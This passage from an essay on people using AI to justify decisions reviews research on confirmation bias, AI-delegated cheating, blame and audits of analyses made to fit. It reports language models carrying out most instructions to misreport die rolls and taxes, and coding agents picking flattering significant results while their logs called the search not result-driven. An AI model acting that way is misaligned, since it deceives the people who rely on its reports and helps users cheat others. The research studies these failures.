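In the second experiment, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants, who make such decisions in their jobs, showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made them more alert. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have been less prejudiced already, or more careful about how they answered.

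Later studies of professionals did find something similar. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three imaginary crimes each and asked where they would go to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. In a cash machine robbery, for instance, one place was near the motorway, where officers generally expect such robbers to go. Officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 out of 7 when it fitted police intuition and 4.9 when it didn't. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, also found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice on triage more when it agreed with their own judgement.

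Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but a gap of 0.4 points is modest, and the officers trusted even advice that contradicted them to some extent. The gap is also not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and the AI picks the right one of two places 70% of the time. If the AI also picks the motorway, it has a 90% chance of being right. If it picks the other place, it has a 37% chance. A rational officer would therefore trust the AI more when it agreed, and would go to the motorway in both cases. The experiment with the teachers is better evidence of bias, because a teacher's ethnicity is no reason to believe a bad prediction.

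Child welfare workers in an American county behaved in much the same way in their real jobs. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of meetings where caseworkers had an algorithm's risk score. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score differed from their decision, they were unlikely to change the decision, and they said that the algorithm put too much weight on old records and lacked context. Those criticisms may well be fair. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the agent that disliked a negative estimate also had a sensible objection to it.

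Someone who accepts AI advice only when it agrees with her isn't using it to decide, since a contrary answer wouldn't have changed her mind. She may not realise this, because as she sees it, she consulted the AI and it happened to be right.

AI advice can still change the minds of people who are only leaning one way. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision and found that, on average, it moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise. The model was sycophantic, in that it flattered people and gave them more reasons for their own side than for the other. Perhaps the few opposing reasons had more effect because people hadn't thought of them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the approving chatbot that made people surer of themselves was instructed to take the user's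 side, so it presumably offered fewer such reasons.

If that explanation is right, the Leeds manager's first, neutral request might have changed her mind if she had made it a month earlier, when she was only inclined to close the office. Once she had drafted the letter ending the lease, she was no longer in the same position as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants.

Training may also affect how people treat AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public. It also cautions that reducing excessive trust in AI doesn't automatically reduce unwarranted distrust.

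### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to the machine

People can also use AI to avoid spelling out something they would be embarrassed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by over-reporting. Some reported their rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

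| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These results come from 597 people whom the researchers assigned to report in one of the four ways. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

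A person who cheats with explicit rules has to state the lie, such as "if I roll a 1, report a 6". The dial lets them ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. But honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write out every rule, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

A manager normally gives a chatbot written instructions, and these produced much less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description. People didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants told machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85.0%. A quarter is a better guide to what people might ask of a chatbot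 than the 85% found with the dial, though a manager who types only "maximise savings" is doing something close to turning the dial.

Across the two experiments, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment. Warnings usually reduced cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less effective.

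The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. Misreporting a die roll is also a plain lie, while the Leeds manager needs only a one-sided argument, which developers allow their models to write. Using AI probably still removes a person who might refuse. If she asked a junior analyst to leave out the lease penalty, he might object or mention it to the finance director.

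Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is experimental evidence of selection, though the sums were small and the agents' records were unusually transparent. Still, a manager who has used three chatbots for a year knows roughly which of them tends to produce objections.

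A vague instruction may also protect the person who gives it from other people's blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which one party tells another to make money, and the other decides on its own to hack into banks. People blamed the hacker more than the party who gave the instruction, whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

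### Does the algorithm take the blame?

Legal scholars have worried that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. If a freed defendant reoffends, a judge who followed a computer's advice could point to the score, while a judge who overruled it would look reckless. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, or had followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

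In the first two samples, which totaled 2,765 people, a judge who followed the algorithm got slightly more blame than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. A judge who overruled it also got slightly more, by 6%. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the algorithm made no significant difference.

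Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected to use his or her own judgement. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of following the advice, though they warn that the estimate isn't very robust. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. A manager with a very deferential board might therefore have reason to fear ignoring an AI's advice.

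In an experiment with real money, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished selfish behaviour less when the person had been advised to be selfish, and more when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not affect the punishment, but participants held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human.

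These results may differ from those for the judge because people expect a judge to think independently, and might be more forgiving of an ordinary person who was talked into being greedy. A manager who presents a closure to the board is probably more like the judge.

A human colleague may also be easier to blame than an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and that nobody knew which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they held a person 7 to 14 points more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as that person. The researchers attribute the difference to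 a belief that AI has less freedom to choose. They hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

On the whole, an AI seems to offer a decision-maker no more protection from blame than a human adviser does, and possibly less, but some evidence points the other way. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that input from an AI made people see its users as less responsible for racial bias. The effect may also vary by country. Chinese survey respondents blamed the authorities less for errors involving AI, while Dutch respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by an official.

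Officials may believe otherwise, and their motives depend on what they believe. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the judges expected to receive less of the blame if things went wrong when the algorithm had recommended leniency. They may also simply have found the recommendation informative. Leib and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms.

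### Reasons to keep quiet about the AI

Some evidence suggests that people trust a decision less when they know AI was involved. If so, someone who wants to justify a decision will usually do better by hiding the AI's role. In an experiment already described, Cheng and colleagues found that readers trusted the same advice less when they thought an AI had written it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied decisions about how to redistribute money between people. Most participants preferred that an algorithm decide, yet participants rated decisions by humans more favourably.

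Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-examined an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty by about 15%. Telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not change their behaviour, much as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

Together, these results give the Leeds manager little reason to tell the board about the chatbot. Its arguments will probably be about as persuasive under her own name, and the board may trust them more. Gaining authority from AI therefore looks like a weak motive for using it to justify a decision, at least when the audience has no special faith in AI, and people are more likely to hide that they used it. The undisclosed use of chatbots in the humanities grants and the Birmingham football ban fits that pattern. But people also hide AI use for other reasons, and the Birmingham officers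 didn't have permission to use it.

Managers may sometimes have reason to mention that they used AI. A board that has just paid for an expensive AI system may want to hear that managers use it, and a chief executive may mention AI to look modern, whatever the AI recommends. Both would be examples of legitimising use. The advantage of not mentioning AI could also shrink as AI becomes more common, because once directors assume that a chatbot drafted every memo, silence will no longer make them think that a person did the work.

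### What the experiments leave out

In the die game, an honest player earned 35 cents on average and one who cheated as much as possible earned 60, a difference of 25 cents. A manager who persuades a board to close an office may gain a promotion, or lose her job if the closure fails. Higher stakes could make her more willing to cheat or more afraid of being caught, and an experiment with such small stakes can't show which.

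The experiments on blame also miss much of this question, because participants judge who was at fault for a decision that has already gone badly. The Leeds manager first needs the board's approval, and if the closure goes smoothly, nobody will look for someone to blame. An AI's support might help her a great deal in getting that approval, even if it gave her no protection from blame later.

Her audience also differs from survey participants, who spend a few minutes on a stranger's mistake and have no stake in the answer. Directors know the manager, may have favoured the closure, and could face questions about why they approved it. A company that expects a lawsuit cares less about average blame on a ten-point scale than about whether a particular judge or regulator will accept its reasons. Its lawyers might want a favourable assessment on file even if it wouldn't impress the public, or might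 prefer no chat logs at all.

Most importantly, few of these participants had made up their minds before they saw the AI's advice, and none had committed an organisation to anything. A company could run a more relevant test on its own managers. It would take real proposals for which either answer was defensible, have each manager record a provisional choice, and then give her an AI assessment randomly chosen to support or oppose it. The company would count how many managers changed their minds, how many attached the assessment to their board papers, and how many of those mentioned that an AI had written it.

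## How an auditor could detect an analysis made to fit

An auditor who doubted the Leeds memo would probably start by looking for mistakes. That would expose an imaginary football match, but a competent analysis that the manager picked because it suited her may contain no mistakes. Better methods involve comparing the analysis with others she could have ordered, or examining how she got it. Researchers have developed most of these methods for statistics and have tried few of them on written advice.

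### Sound analyses with opposite conclusions

In the persona experiment, Miao and colleagues also had reviewers check the agents' analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis, and 78% passed by majority vote. The AI's pass rates for the two opposing beliefs did not differ significantly on any of the four research questions, so a pass did not indicate which belief an agent had started from.

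The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, without the 99 other specifications each agent had tried. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another and passed 69% of the analyses on average. A manager whose analysis failed could reasonably hope that the next reviewer would pass it.

Better agents will make this kind of review even less useful. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna to analyse about 3,000 samples of data on a minimum-wage increase and give the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. A stronger model judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. Yet GPT-6-Luna chose each of the four main measures of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not.

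Reading many reports from the same source only sometimes helps. An auditor could look for a suspicious cluster of results just inside the significance threshold, and the minimum-wage analyses did show one. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that simple forms of selective reporting can produce the same pattern of statistics as honest reporting of larger effects. An auditor may therefore be unable to distinguish a department that withholds its weak results from one that reports everything and has found larger effects.

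### Where a result falls among the alternatives

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results that other reasonable analyses of the same data would have given. Their measure, the m-value, is the probability that an analysis path drawn from the plausible ones would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. A path, or specification, is one complete set of analysis choices. The more familiar p-value is the probability that the same analysis, run on new data, would give a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.

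Let t be the reported result and T(A) the result that path A gives on the same data. If the claim had a direction before anyone saw the data, such as "immigration reduces support for welfare", the m-value is the probability that T(A) lies at least as far in that direction as t. If the researcher could have reported an effect in either direction, it is twice the smaller tail:

m = 2 × min{Pr[T(A) ≤ t], Pr[T(A) ≥ t]}

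Nobody can list every plausible path, so the researchers estimate the m-value with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. (A bootstrap normally estimates uncertainty by resampling data, whereas this one resamples analyses.) It has five steps:

1. A model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and of one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents take each role and try many specifications, as in the persona experiment.
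3. Software logs every specification, including those the agent would never have reported.
4. A reviewing model removes the specifications with major errors.
5. The auditor counts how many of the rest give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

Suppose 200 logged paths remain after the review, and 6 of them give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If the claim's direction was fixed from the start, m is 6/200, or 0.03. If the researcher would have reported a striking result in either direction, and these 6 are the smaller tail, m doubles to 0.06. An auditor with a cut-off of 0.05 would flag the report in the first case but not in the second.

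Six is also a small count. If the paths were independent, the standard error of the 0.03 estimate would be √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or about 0.012, so the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.05. Paths from the same agent tend to resemble one another, which makes the estimate even less certain.

For the immigration question, 4,392 specifications passed the review, and producing the whole set cost about $100. Miao and colleagues used these specifications to calculate two-sided m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of the m-values would have been below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

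The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Some of the human analyses may also have been wrong, since they needed only a usable z-score, while the agents' specifications had to pass a review for major errors. One human analysis had a z-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. An analyst can get a z-score that extreme by mistake, for example by treating thousands of people in one country as independent evidence about the effect of its immigration level.

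### What a low m-value can't prove

A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but not that it is wrong or that anyone acted in bad faith. If most analysts make the same mistake, the one who avoids it may get a low m-value.

Gao and Xiao met the same difficulty when they used agents to check published papers. For one paper, they examined several ways of constructing the sample, and only the published one gave a significant result. They also found a test that appeared in an earlier public version of a paper but not in the published one. When they reproduced the test, it still showed no effect. Either finding would interest an auditor, but Gao and Xiao stress that neither establishes selective reporting. Authors may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, or may have changed an analysis during review, so they should get a chance to respond before anyone publishes such an assessment.

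An auditor who screens many reports will also flag many honest ones. Suppose analysts fitted 100 of 1,000 reports to a conclusion, and 40% of those 100 have m-values below 0.05. About 5% of the 900 honest reports will too. An auditor who flags every m-value below 0.05 would flag 40 fitted reports and about 45 honest ones.

A high m-value doesn't rule out an analysis made to fit, either. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. That range includes significant results in both directions, so a researcher could have chosen either conclusion and still had an m-value above 0.05.

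The m-value also depends on whose analyses the auditor collects. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an anti-immigration result look ordinary. In the example with 200 paths, suppose the auditor adds 100 paths from such a persona, and 20 of them are at least as extreme as the report. The m-value rises from 0.03 to 26/300, or about 0.09, although neither the report nor the data has changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. When they rebuilt their set of analyses with a different agent and model, the two sets gave the same classification at the 0.05 cut-off 93% of the time.

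Another problem is that personas may have little effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment on immigration with its original prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, the average z-scores of the two sides again differed widely, by 4.5. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, they differed by less than half a point, and in the opposite direction from the assigned beliefs. The large gap in the original experiment therefore depended on the model and not just on the repeated rounds and reminders. If personas no longer push agents towards different analyses, the auditor may collect too narrow a set, and a reasonable but uncommon analysis will look more extreme than it is.

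### Replaying the agent on other data

Gunsilius and colleagues use a method called selective replay, which keeps an agent's instructions fixed and changes the data. It estimates how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when that analysis gives a flattering result.

To show why agents' results need correcting, researchers first invented data in which an employment programme had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect in 54% of the datasets, and GPT-6-Luna reported one in 98%. A sound test chosen in advance would find one in about 5%.

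One of their real examples used the immigration survey. GPT-6-Luna received a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. It tried six measures of support for welfare and reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think the government should support the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. The finding hardly suited the client. The agent had chosen that measure because it had "the clearest negative estimate", though its log described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Selective replay then worked as follows:

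1. The researchers drew random subsamples of the data, each containing 16 of the 46 countries.
2. They ran the agent's original code on each subsample, and separated those that gave a p-value of 0.0123 or less from the rest.
3. They restarted the agent with its original prompt on 500 subsamples from each group, and counted how often it chose the same analysis.
4. They used the two rates to correct the p-value.

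The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 flattering subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of the other 500 (6.4%). With a for the first rate, b for the second and p for the original p-value, the correction is

corrected p = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

which gives about 0.030. If there were no real effect, a p-value this small would turn up in 1.23% of datasets. But the agent is more likely to report this analysis in those datasets, so they make up about 3% of the occasions on which a reader would see it. If a and b were equal, the p-value would stay the same.

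The result remained significant after the correction, so an agent can favour flattering results and still report a real one. Its m-value was 0.23, so an auditor relying on that alone would have noticed nothing unusual.

Selective replay cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings on the invented employment programme from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed some real effects. When the researchers added a moderate true effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the replay test rejected the agent's null hypothesis about half the time. With a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%.

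An auditor can't rely on the agent to correct its own p-value. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay correction gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194 tests.

Selective replay needs hundreds of runs and data that the auditor can split into many independent units, such as people or countries. It fails if the agent almost never repeats its original choice of analysis. In 19 of 99 invented datasets, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate.

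More importantly for the Leeds case, Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results. If the manager rewrites her request because she dislikes a reply, nobody can replay that selection.

### Choices missing from the list

The agents in the Agentic Bootstrap varied seven kinds of analytic choice that the researchers had listed beforehand. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) argues that fixed lists leave out consequential choices and so understate how much the results could vary. Its main example is a study of red cards in football, in which Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions using a list of 21 slots, and 33% of 1,120 items fitted none of them.

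ForkSCOPE builds the list from the analyses. A model extracts each decision from the code and merges different descriptions of the same action. It then checks whether one competent analyst could take two of these actions in the same script. If not, the actions are rival answers to one question, which the researchers call a fork.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks. Of the decision points that analyses reached most often, 60% had no counterpart in the original study's codebook. How an AI analysis estimated its standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with whether it supported the hypothesis. Few board members would think to question such a technical detail.

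A reader could recover only about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions from their written reports, and 53% of the human teams', so an auditor also needs the code.

ForkSCOPE's list of forks is not definitive. Repeated runs on the same input gave between 281 and 317 forks, though the common ones were stable. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804. The system can show an auditor which choices were available and where analysts disagreed, but not why a particular analyst chose one option over another.

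### Rules and records

Baumann and colleagues say that manipulation through the choice of model and prompt is "virtually undetectable" afterwards, so they put more weight on prevention. They recommend that researchers register their hypotheses, statistical tests, model, prompt and settings before the analysis, and later report every combination they tried. Daley and colleagues recommend something similar for product tests at Meta, where staff should base the decision to launch on measures, success criteria and a duration they fixed before the test began.

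When a model has labelled texts, an auditor can also have people who don't know which result the client wants label a random sample. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. The rate was 30% to 38% with the model's labels, whether alone or mixed with human labels without a correction. But a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Statistical methods that combine both kinds of label can bring false positives down to about 5%, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

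Full logs help with a wider range of analyses. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could find four kinds of fault in research by automated systems, including choosing results after seeing them. With only the finished paper, the auditor did little better than chance. It did much better with the logs and code, because it could compare the reported result with all the other results. The study recommends that journals require logs and code.

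Meta's audit of finished sessions applies this idea to staff. It checks for requests or proposals to search across measures or time periods for a significant result, to exclude data after seeing the results, or to extend a test that is already running. An employee looking for a fault in the data may have good reason to search this widely, so the audit has to distinguish exploration from a search for evidence to justify a launch. Daley and colleagues don't report how often it does this correctly.

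### Reversing the request

An auditor who has the original prompt can run it again with the preferred conclusion reversed. If the Leeds manager wrote "we are thinking of closing this office", the second version would say "we are thinking of keeping this office open", with the same files attached. Replies vary from run to run, so the auditor should run each version perhaps twenty times, then count how many replies recommend closure and how many mention the lease penalty.

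Gunsilius and colleagues did something close to this with their think-tank request. The agent led with the same analysis as before in 13 of 20 runs with the pro-immigration version and 11 of 20 with an anti-immigration version. The client's politics apparently made little difference, but selective replay had shown that the agent favoured significant results. By reversing the request, an auditor can detect a lean towards what the client wants, but not a general tendency to pick striking findings.

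The check is also uninformative when the manager openly asks for one side. Every model Pradhan and colleagues tested would argue either side at nearly full strength, so the reversed request would produce a good case for staying in Leeds. Some forms of pressure have no opposite. If the manager asked "Are you sure?" only about the facts she disliked, the auditor would have to ask the same about the other facts and see whether the model abandoned those too.

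### What a second account hides

The manager can get round all these checks to some extent by trying things first on a private account.

| Check | What the auditor needs | How private attempts defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| m-value | The data and the exact question | She picks the most favourable result that still looks typical |
| Selective replay | The data, original prompt and same model | She finds an analysis privately, then specifies it in the official prompt |
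| ForkSCOPE | Code and reports from many analyses | The analyses she discarded are missing |
| Fixing the configuration in advance | A dated plan that nobody can alter | She registers the configuration that has already worked |
| Human-labelled sample | The original texts and independent labellers | If she can see the sample, she tries configurations until one matches it well enough |
| Full logs and session audits | Every session, with the code | The official log contains one tidy session |
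| Reversed request | The prompt, files, system prompt and same model | She submits only a neutral prompt that already gave the right answer |

Selective replay fails completely in this situation. If the official prompt spells out the whole analysis, the agent will choose it on every subsample, so a and b will both be 1 and the p-value will not change. The m-value is more reliable, because it depends on the reported result and not on the number of earlier attempts. But a set of comparisons costs about $100, so the manager could calculate the m-value herself and stop just short of the cut-off.

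Controlling the data helps more than watching the account. To repeat the work of Meta's agent at home, an employee would first have to get the data out of internal company systems, whereas the Leeds manager can paste her rent figures into any chatbot. An auditor can also hold back part of the data and run the registered analysis on that part. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed registering an analysis to be run on the next language model released, which nobody can try in advance. That could suit a research project, but a board with a lease deadline may not be able to wait.

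### Advice without statistics

The Leeds memo has no p-value to correct and no code to rerun. An auditor can't split one office into random subsamples, and no set of human labels can settle whether the office should close. Miao and colleagues designed the m-value for quantitative claims and have applied it to a fixed dataset and question.

Meta's experience suggests that free text is harder to control. When the company connected its agent to an internal question-and-answer forum, where no template or traceable table constrained the replies, their correctness, as scored by an AI judge, dropped meaningfully. Daley and colleagues take this as evidence that the constraints had accounted for much of the agent's correctness.

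An auditor could still borrow the idea behind the m-value. She could give several models the lease, the accounts and the client list, collect 200 memos from different neutral prompts, and score how strongly each recommends closure. If only six recommended it as strongly as the manager's memo, she would have reason to ask how the manager got hers. But the scores would depend on who or what judges the memos, and models that share a bias could make a slanted memo look typical. The comparison would also fail if the manager had supplied the documents and left out the lease.

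Checking the memo against the original documents takes less work and doesn't require the manager's prompts. It can show that she left out the exit penalty even if no one can find out how many replies she discarded. The board could also have its own secretary request the assessment, with the lease attached. The manager could still try the chatbot at home first, but she would no longer choose which reply the board reads.

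## What courts and records laws let outsiders see

An auditor can examine only what someone hands over. Courts and records laws can force people to hand over more, at least in public bodies. Judges were dealing with invented reasons long before chatbots, and their rules work well when an agency changes its reasons late, but less well when it prepares good ones in time.

### The reasons an agency gave when it acted

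American courts judge a federal agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers surrender those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders could convert theirs into shares in the new company. The Commission said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

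The Supreme Court held that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers also argued that managers have so much control over a reorganisation that a strict rule made sense. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground, however sound, because the Commission hadn't relied on it when making the order.

When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, the Court said the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time it ruled for the Commission. A challenger who wins under the Chenery rule may therefore gain only a delay, which a chatbot could shorten.

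The Chenery rule also depends on when the agency formally acted, which may be well after somebody made up their mind. Suppose an official privately decides on Monday to close a benefits office, has a chatbot write the reasons on Tuesday, and signs the order on Wednesday. A challenger can't use Chenery against those reasons, because they were written before she signed.

### A contrived reason for a census question

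In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court described what had happened before the request.

Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. The division's letter of request drew heavily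 on contributions from Ross's department, and the division then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to his department. It didn't rule that a citizenship question was unlawful. A different majority held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence Ross had, so a competent analysis was not enough for the Court to uphold the decision.

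The judgment still leaves officials a lot of room. The Court called it "hardly improper" for an agency head to arrive with a favoured policy and have staff lawyers substantiate its legal basis. A court also cannot reject a stated reason merely because the agency had unstated ones too. Substantiating use, in Boswell's sense, is therefore often lawful. Suppose an official wants to close a benefits office for political reasons but also sincerely thinks it wastes money. She could probably rely on a chatbot's memo about waste even if a contrary memo would not have stopped her.

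### Getting behind the official file

A court normally sees only the administrative record, the file of material the agency says it considered. A challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to question officials or demand other documents.

Soon after the census challengers sued, Ross added a memo to the record disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the government added more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The judge had also allowed the challengers to look for evidence outside the record. The Supreme Court thought that he had allowed this too early, but that the 12,000 pages largely justified it afterwards.

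National Law Review's *Going Beyond* reports that the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use the bad-faith exception to look beyond the record. Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point in the census case, feared "an endless morass of discovery" if judges allowed this more readily. His concern was reasonable, because almost any important policy has opponents who doubt its stated motive.

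The threshold is a particular problem when a chatbot has written the reasons, because the prompt may be the best evidence of bad faith and the challenger can't demand it without already having some. In the humanities grants case, the use of ChatGPT was discovered after the judge made the government search again for documents. The judge might not have required that second search if the government's file had been more convincing.

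### Britain's duty to make inquiries

English judges can also ask whether an official knew enough to decide. This test comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep the grammar schools that the previous council had agreed to replace. Teachers had threatened not to help select the pupils, so the education secretary ordered the council to carry out the earlier plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers.

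An authority's duty to make inquiries is not very demanding. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, cites a 2014 ruling that a court will not step in merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. It will do so only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should also have to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the present standard is strict enough to require this. Huq thinks it is, because the more an official relies on a system without knowing how well it works, the more likely the decision is to be irrational.

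An Australian example suggests what such a duty could expose. According to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, Tasmanian officials said they had deemed a hotel developer's job forecasts "reasonable" after using Copilot, although the state's Treasury had questioned the forecasts. Officials rarely cite a chatbot's authority so openly. A judge who accepted Huq's argument could ask why these officials thought Copilot could check a jobs forecast.

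The duty is less useful against a competent memo, because it concerns whether an official was well informed, not whether she was sincere. A leading prompt might still count against her. If she asked a chatbot only for reasons to close an office, she would struggle to show that she had asked herself whether closing it was right.

Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law has given people stronger rights over significant decisions that a machine makes alone using their personal data. They can get information about the decision, make their case, have a human step in and contest the result. Huq points out that these rights don't apply where a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. They would therefore not cover a decision that an official makes herself and then justifies with a machine's reasons.

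### Are prompts public records?

Records laws let outsiders ask for documents without suing anyone. Officials and regulators have begun to decide whether these laws cover chats with AI, and they disagree.

The British approach is the most open. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, published its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. Under this guidance, when staff use AI for work, the Freedom of Information Act covers both their prompts and the AI's replies if the authority holds them. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when someone requests them. The usual exemptions still apply.

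Whether an AI chat at an American federal agency counts as a federal record depends on how the agency used the reply. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, lists factors such as whether the agency relied on the material in making a decision or circulated it. Prompts that staff save in an agency system and share with colleagues are likely to be records, but research results that nobody used probably aren't. Each agency decides for itself which materials qualify. Even when a chat is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it as soon as it has produced the document the chat helped create.

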